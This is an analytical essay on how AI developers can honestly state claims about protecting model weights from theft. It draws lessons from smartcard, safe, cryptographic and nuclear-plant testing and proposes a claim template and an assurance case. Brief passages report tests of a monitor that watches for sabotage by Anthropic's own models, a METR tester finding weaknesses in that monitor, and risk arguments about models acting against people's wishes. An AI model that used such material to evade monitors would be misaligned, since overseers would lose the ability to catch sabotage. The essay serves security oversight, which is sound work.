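#### Putting a price on what testers receive

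AI developers could borrow a rule from smartcard evaluators. Laboratories may use "open samples", chips on which they can run their own test programs and bypass some of the protections. As in an assumed-breach test, this saves the testers work that an attacker would have to do. ENISA adds between 0 and 9 points to the attack's score, depending on how hard it would be for an outsider to get such a sample. The laboratory also estimates the score for an attacker without an open sample, and normally uses the lower of the two scores.

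A developer that gives its testers an administrator's laptop could likewise report how hard it thinks it would be for an attacker to get one. But it has no agreed table for rating that difficulty, and RAND's scores for bribery are only a rough substitute.

The larger difference is that a smartcard is a fixed object. A laboratory can buy several identical cards and destroy some of them, whereas an AI developer has only one organisation and has to keep it running during the test. Its staff and software will also be different a few months later.

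### Safes: named tools and working minutes

UL, an American testing company, rates safes by trying to break into them. A safe earns the TL-30 rating if testers fail to get in through the door or front face within 30 minutes, using hand tools, drills, grinders, power saws and devices that apply pressure. They succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches. A TL-15 safe has to last 15 minutes against a shorter list of tools. Testers use cutting torches only for TRTL ratings and explosives only for TXTL ratings.

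The European standard for safes, EN 1143-1, combines tools and time into one score. Each tool has a fixed value and a rate per minute. Testers multiply the rate by the minutes of use and add the fixed value, so a minute with a powerful cutter counts for more than a minute with a crowbar. As in Common Criteria, the easiest successful attack determines the grade.

In some ways the test is harder on the safe than a burglary would be. UL's testers study the manufacturer's drawings first, work in good light and don't have to worry about noise. The clock also stops when they rest or change tools, so a 30-minute attack may take much longer from start to finish. A buyer who expects an amateur burglar to get in after 30 minutes may therefore be too pessimistic.

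But burglars can do things the testers can't. They can take the safe away and open it elsewhere, threaten the manager into giving them the combination, or bring a tool that isn't on the list. They may also have a whole weekend to work. At Easter 2015, burglars at a safe-deposit company in London's Hatton Garden bypassed the vault door by drilling through the concrete wall. A cabinet blocked the hole, so they left and returned two nights later with more equipment. An alarm had sounded on the first night, but the police did not come.

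The best feature of these ratings is that another rating covers the tools that one excludes. A buyer who sees "TL" can find out that "TRTL" exists and ask whether torches are a concern. But when a developer announces that an attack "by experts" failed, readers have no hint that allowing zero-days would have made it a different test.

Working minutes are a less useful measure of security for model weights. Thirty minutes of resistance is valuable if a guard arrives in ten, but intruders in a computer network can stay for months without anyone noticing. A list of tools also goes out of date much faster for software than for safes, because a server that resisted every known attack on Monday may be open to a newly found zero-day on Tuesday.

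### Cryptography: naming the attacker's powers

Cryptographers define security in terms of a game between an attacker and a system that holds a secret key. They specify what the attacker can ask the system to do.

In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can ask the system to encrypt any message they choose. The attacker then submits two messages of the same length. The system picks one at random, encrypts it and sends back the result, and the attacker tries to work out which message it was. An encryption scheme is secure against this attack if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power can do noticeably better than guessing.

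In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also ask the system to decrypt anything except the encrypted message they are trying to identify.

That power can make a great difference. Suppose a scheme generates a fresh stream of random-looking bits for each message and flips the message's bits wherever the stream has a 1. A good scheme of this type is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks. But in a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can flip the last bit of the encrypted message and request a decryption of the altered version, which is allowed because only the unaltered version is forbidden. The system returns the original message with its last bit flipped, so the attacker needs only one request to recover the message.

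Real systems sometimes give attackers this power by accident. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some web servers' error messages revealed whether a decrypted message had the correct format. An attacker could recover the secret for a recorded session by sending such a server about a million altered messages.

Cryptographers can often state a numerical bound as well. When the stream scheme above uses AES, a standard cipher that works on 16-byte blocks, an attacker who sees *q* blocks has an advantage over guessing of at most

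*q*<sup>2</sup>/2<sup>128</sup> + 2*ε*,

where *ε* is the attacker's chance of telling AES apart from a random shuffling of blocks. For 2<sup>40</sup> blocks, or about 18 terabytes, the first term is about 1 in 280 trillion. Nobody has proved that *ε* is small. Cryptographers believe it is because experts have tried to break AES for more than two decades and failed, so their confidence also rests on failed attacks. But those experts had the full design and could use any mathematical method they liked, and they could make their names by succeeding. A red team with five weeks and a list of banned methods provides much weaker evidence.

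People misread these results by applying them to a whole product. The security definition for ECDSA, the signature method in the YubiKey, lets an attacker request signatures on any messages. It doesn't let the attacker hold a probe next to the chip, as Roche's attack did, and that attack needed no flaw in the mathematics of ECDSA. The definition also excludes stolen keys and bribed staff.

These definitions limit what attackers have but not how they use it, and a developer could define attackers the same way. A claim about "anyone with one administrator's permissions" covers plans that nobody has thought of, unlike a claim about "anyone who uses the testers' methods." But the developer's evidence would be weaker than a proof, because a red team tries only some of the plans open to an administrator, while cryptographers can prove a statement about every possible plan, given their assumptions.

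### Nuclear plants: an attacker defined by the regulator

US nuclear plants must be able to defend against the "design basis threat", an attacker that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines. The public version describes well-trained people who are willing to kill and to die. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and the help of an insider, and they may also attack the plant's computers. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the details of their weapons secret.

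The government is responsible for stopping attackers stronger than the design basis threat. Since the 1960s, the NRC's rules have excused operators from defending against enemies of the United States, including foreign governments. In 2007, the NRC also decided not to add a deliberate airliner crash to the design basis threat, reasoning that other parts of government protect against hijackings. Someone who hears that a plant can defeat the design basis threat may wrongly conclude that it could survive any terrorist attack.

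The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests each nuclear plant with mock assaults at least once every three years. Attackers with laser-equipped weapons try to reach a set of equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop them.

In the tests of the 1990s, the attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants. Even those tests were too easy, according to a 2003 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Plants had added guards or barriers for the tests, and the attackers had unrealistic weapons and no training in how terrorists operate. The NRC then made the tests harder. GAO staff watched some of the new tests and in 2006 described a plant where attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two. The NRC publishes yearly totals but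 withholds most of the details.

Critics also questioned the mock attackers' independence, because from 2004 the industry's trade association hired them from Wackenhut, a company that guarded nearly half of the plants. A developer that chooses and pays its own red team has a similar conflict of interest.

The most serious criticism was about how the NRC had set the threat. After the attacks of September 2001, NRC staff drafted a stronger version and asked the industry for comments before making their final recommendations. They then removed some of the weapons they had proposed. In a 2006 report, the GAO generally approved of how the staff assessed threats, but said the changes made it look as if the NRC had considered what the industry could afford to resist rather than what terrorists might do. The GAO also found that the commissioners had no clear criteria for deciding how much a private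 guard force could reasonably be expected to handle.

AI developers currently face a stronger version of this conflict because each one can decide which attackers to exclude. Anthropic, for example, wrote its own list of excluded state programmes, though the list may be reasonable. It would be better for a regulator to define the attacker, particularly if it published its reasons and estimated the threat separately from deciding what companies can afford. The NRC also treats insider help as part of the basic threat. A developer that did the same could not leave recruiting insiders out of its claim just because testers can't bribe anyone.

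A mock assault is a better test of security for a reactor than for model weights, because reactor guards know when an assault has begun and need only hold out until help arrives. A developer may not discover that its weights were stolen until someone else is running the model, and responders cannot recover the copies.

The division of responsibility doesn't carry over either. The operator of a nuclear plant can rely on the armed forces to defend it against a foreign army. As far as is publicly known, no government has taken on a similar duty to protect model weights from the attackers that developers exclude. If a developer decides it can't stop a foreign intelligence service, there may be nobody else responsible for doing so.

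## Writing the claim about model weights

No certifier or regulator defines the attacker for AI developers, so each developer decides what to claim about the security of its weights. Published claims are often carefully limited, but few come with a test result. A developer can use a test result, such as a failed attack, to support a claim if it states who attacked, by what means and when.

### What developers claim today

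The most detailed claim comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), first published in February. Anthropic wants the weights of its more capable models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal them. An appendix narrows "most attackers" to most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies.

The claim excludes "sophisticated insiders" as well as targeted state programmes and state-backed groups. Anthropic's definition of these insiders covers anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, although the phrase suggests unusual skill. The claim covers a criminal gang that attacks from outside, but apparently not one that bribes an engineer with that access. A reader who sees "cybercriminal groups" on the list would probably not guess this.

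It is also unclear whether the protections are meant to cover any attacks by states. One passage excludes state programmes only if they specifically target Anthropic, while another describes the protections as covering non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders. If a state exploited the same flaw at thousands of companies, including Anthropic, the attack would seem to be covered under the first passage but not the second.

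Anthropic supports the claim with a list of ten controls. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, and privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic explains the purpose of each control but gives no results from attempts to defeat it. Elsewhere in the document, it does report tests of an AI monitor that looks for sabotage by Anthropic's models. The monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks of one kind and all 37 of a simpler kind.

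Anthropic has also published a well-specified test of its safeguards against misuse. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company compared an automated red-teaming system with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways around its biological-weapons filters. The company had decided in February that the system must match or exceed the combined findings of all the bounty hunters, and it gave the dates of the bounties. Readers would learn more from a result about theft reported in this form than from an eleventh control.

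Anthropic published the second edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. ai.rud.is reports that it lists ten controls and again excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the protections stayed at the same level even though the company disclosed a new internal model somewhat more capable than any it had released. Anthropic's claim had hardly changed, although the new model gave thieves more to gain from stealing weights.

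Other developers' 2025 policies are harder to compare because they mostly set goals. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched dangerous capabilities to recommended RAND security levels, from SL2 to SL4, but did not report how secure the weights were. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required security controls for highly capable models, including regular checks by outside auditors. Neither policy included results from an attempted theft.

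xAI went further in its August 2025 framework, claiming its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. xAI gives no test result for this claim either, and "motivated" has the same fault that Herley found in "a sufficiently motivated attacker". If criminals stole the weights, xAI could hardly deny that they were motivated, but nobody can tell in advance how much skill, money or time the claim covers.

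### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify the story. Anthropic disputed the account, saying RAND had carried out the reviews without access to its internal systems.

That reply is a good reason to doubt some conclusions, but it barely affects others. Reviewers don't need access to conclude that Anthropic is below SL4, because SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state services, and Anthropic says it is not trying to stop states that target it. They also have a reason to rate it slightly below SL3, since RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders with access to sensitive resources, and Anthropic excludes such insiders from its claim.

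Without access to a company's systems, however, reviewers cannot confirm that it has reached SL3. They would need to know that the controls are in place and work against a capable criminal gang, and that staff do not routinely bypass them. If the reviewers could not see Anthropic's systems, they might have missed serious weaknesses as well as strengths.

ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) says that the companies can handle routine cyberattacks but remain exposed to advanced espionage by states. Faisal says that a developer at SL3 can keep out criminal syndicates, but the former White House official Brianna Rosen told the Financial Times that neither company is fully at SL3. If she is right, it isn't safe to assume that the companies can keep syndicates out.

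The following table shows the different conclusions that a failed attack and a review support. It applies when the red team was competent but could not use the excluded attack vectors.

| Statement | Review without access | Failed attack by a limited team |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not aim to stop states | Supported by the developer's own documents | Not addressed |
| A particular control exists | Supported only by the developer's word | Supported if the testers ran into it |
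| The control works against the testers' methods | Not supported | Supported |
| The untested routes have defences | Supported only by the developer's word | Not supported |
| The developer can stop a state | Not supported | Not supported |

Combining the two would not fill in the last row. A developer could improve on both by letting reviewers inspect the defences on routes that testers may not attack. According to Mehta, Rosen thinks better security would require developers to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and limit employees' access. An inspector can check all three without bribing anyone or tampering with a delivery. Inspection can reveal that a defence is missing, but not how well the defences would hold against a real attempt.

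The same measures could slow the development of new models, which gives companies a reason to delay adopting them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

### What the EU code and the SL5 standard add

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to set a "security goal" that names the attackers their defences should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. A claim that left out every insider with access to the weights would be hard to reconcile with that goal.

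The code also calls for outside security reviews and for red-teaming of networks and buildings, although a developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. It leaves the choice of attack vectors largely to the developer. A developer could therefore set a goal of resisting attackers who have zero-days, and then hire testers who have none. It should disclose this in its claim, because someone who read the goal and the test result together would naturally assume that they concerned the same attacker.

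Compliance with the draft SL5 standard is harder to verify because no developer can hire a red team as large and well funded as the state operations that SL5 is meant to stop. Most of the evidence would have to come from inspecting designs, equipment, suppliers and staff procedures. Testers could still check individual barriers, preferably from a starting position that the developer gives them.

A developer that passed such an inspection could truthfully claim to meet the standard's requirements. To claim that it could stop the matching class of attacker, it would also have to show that the requirements are enough to stop that attacker. A standard makes that argument easier to examine, because critics can look for an attack that would succeed against a developer that meets every requirement.

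### A template for the claim

A claim based on a failed attack should cover ten points. Here they are for the earlier example, with imaginary dates and findings added.

| Point | What the developer would write |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider limited to the means and effort below |
| Means used | Deceptive emails, a search for badly configured cloud storage, and attempts to gain extra permissions |
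| Means excluded | Barred: zero-days, implants, covert entry and recruitment. Not tried: telephone calls and prompt-triggered code execution |
| Means granted | An ordinary employee's account |
| Effort | Six testers for five weeks, or 30 person-weeks, of which 15 went on gaining permissions |
| System and date | The main servers storing the weights of the newest model, 7 September to 9 October 2026 |
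| Result | The testers copied no weights, because no account they controlled had permission to reach the servers. The defenders noticed them on day nine |
| Assumptions | The defenders did not know about the test, and the log is complete |
| Untested routes | Backup servers, removal of storage devices, suppliers' access, and administrators with direct access |
| Events that end the claim | A change to the permission system, a move to new servers, a relevant break-in, or the end of March 2027 |

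The excluded means and the untested routes need separate entries. A means is a tool, such as a deceptive email, and a route is a path to the weights. The testers could search for badly configured storage, but they never searched the backup servers because the developer had put those out of scope. A list of excluded means would not have shown that the backup servers went untested.

The result should include what stopped the testers, which here was the permission system. Readers can then ask whether a stronger attacker could get around that system, and the developer knows to withdraw the claim if the system changes in a way that undermines it.

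The "attacker" entry is deliberately narrower than "cybercriminals" because criminal syndicates can often use zero-days and bribes, and six testers without either do not represent them. The developer could write "cybercriminals" only after testing those routes as well, or after giving testers what those routes would have gained them.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

Suppose the developer's draft announcement reads, "Our weights withstood a state-level red team." It wrote "state-level" because two of the six testers used to work for an intelligence agency. The two may be excellent, but they did not bring the agency's zero-days, its trained recruiters or its legal cover with them. The developer should therefore delete the phrase:

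> Our weights withstood an attack by six testers.

"Withstood" is also too strong. It suggests that the defences met a serious attack and would probably do so again, when the developer knows only that one attempt failed. The next version describes the event:

> Six testers did not manage to copy our weights in five weeks.

"Our weights" could mean every copy of every model, including the backups. The testers attacked the main servers for one model, so the developer adds the system and the dates:

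> Between 7 September and 9 October 2026, six testers tried and failed to copy the weights of our newest model from its main servers.

This is accurate, but it still leaves readers to imagine how the testers attacked. Someone who knows that two of them were once spies might imagine a great deal. The developer therefore adds the means that the testers used, the account that it granted them and the means that it excluded:

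> Six testers who did not use zero-days, planted devices, covert entry or recruited staff failed to copy the weights of our newest model from its main servers between 7 September and 9 October 2026. They sent deceptive emails, searched for badly configured cloud storage and tried to gain more permissions from an employee account we gave them. They did not test our backups. The result is evidence about attackers limited to similar methods and effort, and does not show that we could stop a state or a well-equipped criminal group.

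The developer's announcement names the excluded means of attack first because other people will shorten it. A journalist who quotes only the first sentence will still pass on the most important limitation. The December reviews show how easily a finding changes as people repeat it. Mehta's article places the two companies "at or below" SL3 in the main text but below SL3 in the summary.

The developer loses an impressive headline, and a competitor with a worse test may keep one. That commercial disadvantage is one reason to want regulators or customers to require the same ten points from everybody. The new version does benefit the developer in one way, because the announcement will still have been true if a state later steals the weights with the help of a bribed administrator.

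### Showing the claim as an assurance case

So far the rewritten claim mostly describes the past. Customers and regulators want to know about the present, for instance whether someone using the testers' methods would probably fail today. To draw that conclusion from the test, the developer needs an argument as well as evidence.

An assurance case sets out such an argument so that others can check it. Engineers use assurance cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. The case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, and gives evidence for each. It also records "defeaters", objections that would defeat part of the argument if true.

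The main claim is that an outsider limited to the testers' methods and effort would probably fail to copy the newest model's weights today. It depends on four smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The testers used the permitted methods competently | Their experience and the log of their work | Nobody on the team had attacked a system that trains large models |
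| The permission system stopped them | Records of refused requests from both sides | The servers were offline for maintenance when the testers tried |
| An attacker with these means could not have found another copy | An inventory of every copy of the weights | The developer removed the backup servers from the test |
| Nothing important has changed since the test | A record of changes to software, staff and equipment | The developer has since copied the weights to a new data centre |

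The developer may be able to answer three of the objections by checking the testers' experience, the maintenance schedule and the change record. But the third objection is correct, because the backups were outside the scope. The developer must either test the backups or narrow the main claim to cover only copying the weights from the main servers. The main benefit of writing out the case is that the table shows which conclusion is undermined by the gap about backups, which was already in the template.

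All four claims have to be true, so doubts about them add up. Suppose a reviewer has answered the objections and is 90 per cent confident in each claim. If the claims are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 per cent. If they aren't, it could be as low as 60 per cent, because the four 10 per cent chances of being false could add up to 40 per cent. A developer may therefore be "very confident" in every part of its case even though its main claim is only somewhat likely.

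The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, or reason to give up a conclusion, and a reviewer should look for both. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as a later theft of the weights by the same methods. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If someone had warned the defenders about the test, the weights might still be safe from an attacker using those methods, but the failed attack would no longer be a good reason to think so. Developers may overlook undercutting defeaters because no damage has occurred.

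Anthropic already argues in a similar way about the danger that its own models might act against people's wishes. The August edition divides that argument into eight main claims, some with subclaims, and adds a section on limitations. This structure let thezvi say which steps seemed weak, and let Anthropic note that many of the other claims would fail if the first one did. Readers cannot criticize the company's ten controls against theft in this way, because a list does not show which controls have to work for the weights to be safe.

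One of thezvi's objections also applies to theft. Anthropic lists eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely, but it designed its defences with those eight in mind. Success against them is therefore weak evidence about a danger nobody listed. In its claim about theft, Anthropic groups attacks into six categories, including supply-chain attacks, physical attacks and compromised cloud systems. Testers who choose their own methods, without seeing the categories first, would give better evidence that the categories are complete.

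### When the claim stops being valid

It will always be true that six testers failed in September 2026, but the conclusion that similar attackers would fail today becomes less reliable with time. The developer should therefore give that conclusion an expiry date.

Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect. As ai.rud.is recounts, the company is adding computing power from many providers, some with less mature security than others. It also expects models, and so the attackers who use them, to improve faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes comparatively more attractive as developers make it harder to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

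Zero-days found with AI are another reason to give the claim a short expiry date. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* describes a flaw an AI model found in a line of code that had already passed five million tests.

Six months is a reasonable maximum for how long the claim holds, since Anthropic planned in February to issue a new risk report every three to six months. The six months should start when the test ends, not when the result is published. The August report, for example, covers events only up to 15 July, according to thezvi, who thought a month's delay was long given how fast AI is moving. If a developer takes four months to publish a result, readers should be able to see that only two months remain.

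Some events should end the claim early:

- the developer changes the control that stopped the testers, or puts a copy of the weights somewhere new;
- a vendor announces a serious flaw in software on a tested route;
- the developer stores a much more capable model on the same servers, which may attract stronger attackers;
- someone breaks in by a method that the claim covers, even without reaching the weights.

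The last condition needs careful wording because break-ins vary widely. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key that let them use an unreleased Anthropic model. The key worked for about two weeks, though Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors did not reach any weights.

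Either event should end a claim about theft if the intruders got past a barrier the claim relies on. A developer that waits until after a break-in to decide which barriers those are will be tempted to conclude that the break-in does not count. thezvi expects AI companies to do the same with their safety thresholds, changing the rules when a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. The developer should therefore name the relevant barriers in advance, and preferably let an outside reviewer decide whether an intruder has passed one.

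Sometimes a developer learns that a claim was already wrong when it was published. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It later discovered that its biological-weapons filters had been off for contractors' conversations since May 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company then downgraded its February assessment. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the lack of alerts was no reason for reassurance.

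A similar discovery could undermine the evidence from a failed attack. If the developer finds that it accidentally cut off the testers' internet connection for two of the five weeks, it should withdraw the claim rather than let it expire in March, explain the error and tell anyone who relied on it. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its own verdict in public, because readers can trust a developer's current claims more if it has a record of retracting bad ones.

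### Do detailed exclusions help attackers?

A developer might object that publishing the exclusions would help thieves by showing them what was not tested. An attacker who reads that the testers ignored the backups may well start there.

For the four main exclusions, this danger is small. A state service already knows about zero-days, implants, covert entry and bribery, and RAND has published a list of 38 attack vectors. A service that learns testers offered no bribes still doesn't know which employees would accept one. Anthropic also says publicly that it does not aim to stop targeted state attacks, which seems more useful to a hostile state than knowing that a red team stayed within the law in its tests.

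The objection is much stronger for gaps that a weak attacker could use. An attacker who reads "We did not test our backup servers" learns where to look, and "nobody tried prompt-triggered code execution" suggests an attack that even a lone professional might carry out. The developer should test such gaps before publishing. If it cannot test them in time, it can keep the details confidential, but it must then narrow the public claim so that it does not depend on how those tests would have turned out. Adding "from its main servers" to the claim, for example, narrows it without announcing that the backups might be vulnerable, although a careful attacker could still guess.

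A report can give a useful result without revealing the method. ai.rud.is describes how a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own models. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The public knows who carried out the attack, how long it lasted and roughly how well it worked, but not how to repeat it.

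#### Public, redacted and confidential versions

A developer can also write more than one version of the claim. Anthropic does this with its risk reports, and says it removes from the public version information that would make misuse more likely and commercial secrets whose publication would not benefit the public enough to justify the harm. For its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

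| Version | Readers | What it should contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The rewritten claim, the kinds of attack excluded, the effort, the dates and the expiry conditions | Readers cannot check the evidence |
| Redacted | Anyone | The full assurance case, with visible gaps where the developer removed details | Readers cannot tell how serious the missing details are |
| Confidential | Reviewers and regulators | The log, the untested routes, the attack tree and the answers to objections | Readers have to trust the reviewer, and more people hold sensitive information |

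A redaction can leave readers unsure about every control in a report if it doesn't show which ones it concerns. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction beside its rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights, so readers knew which control to be careful about. In August, it redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying the six. For a reader with no other information, each control then has a 60 per cent chance of having a hidden caveat. If an argument depends on two of the controls, there is only a 13 per cent chance that neither has one (4/10 × 3/9). The caveats may be minor, but the public cannot tell.

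A trusted reviewer could settle the question in one sentence, for instance by confirming that none of the hidden caveats affects the main claim. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that might make this possible. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

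It also wants evaluators to be experts in assessing what AI models can do. Someone with that expertise may not know whether a red team attacked a network competently, so a claim about theft also needs a reviewer with experience of break-ins. The company must also be willing to use outside reviewers. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have asked for an external review of the August report but did not, according to thezvi.

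Under the EU code, signatories similarly send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where the public needs them to assess the risks. The summaries leave out text that would weaken the signatories' security or reveal commercial secrets. An official who has both versions can check whether the summary is fair.

The reviewer should judge whether the public version is fair by asking whether someone who believed it would become less confident after reading the confidential version. In the example, learning that the backups are untested should not surprise a reader, because the public version either says so or covers only the main servers. But if the developer had published "Our weights withstood a state-level red team" and kept the rules of engagement confidential, almost any reader who saw the rules would lose confidence. The developer would then be using secrecy more to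 protect its claim than to protect its weights, and the reviewer should refuse to endorse the public version.
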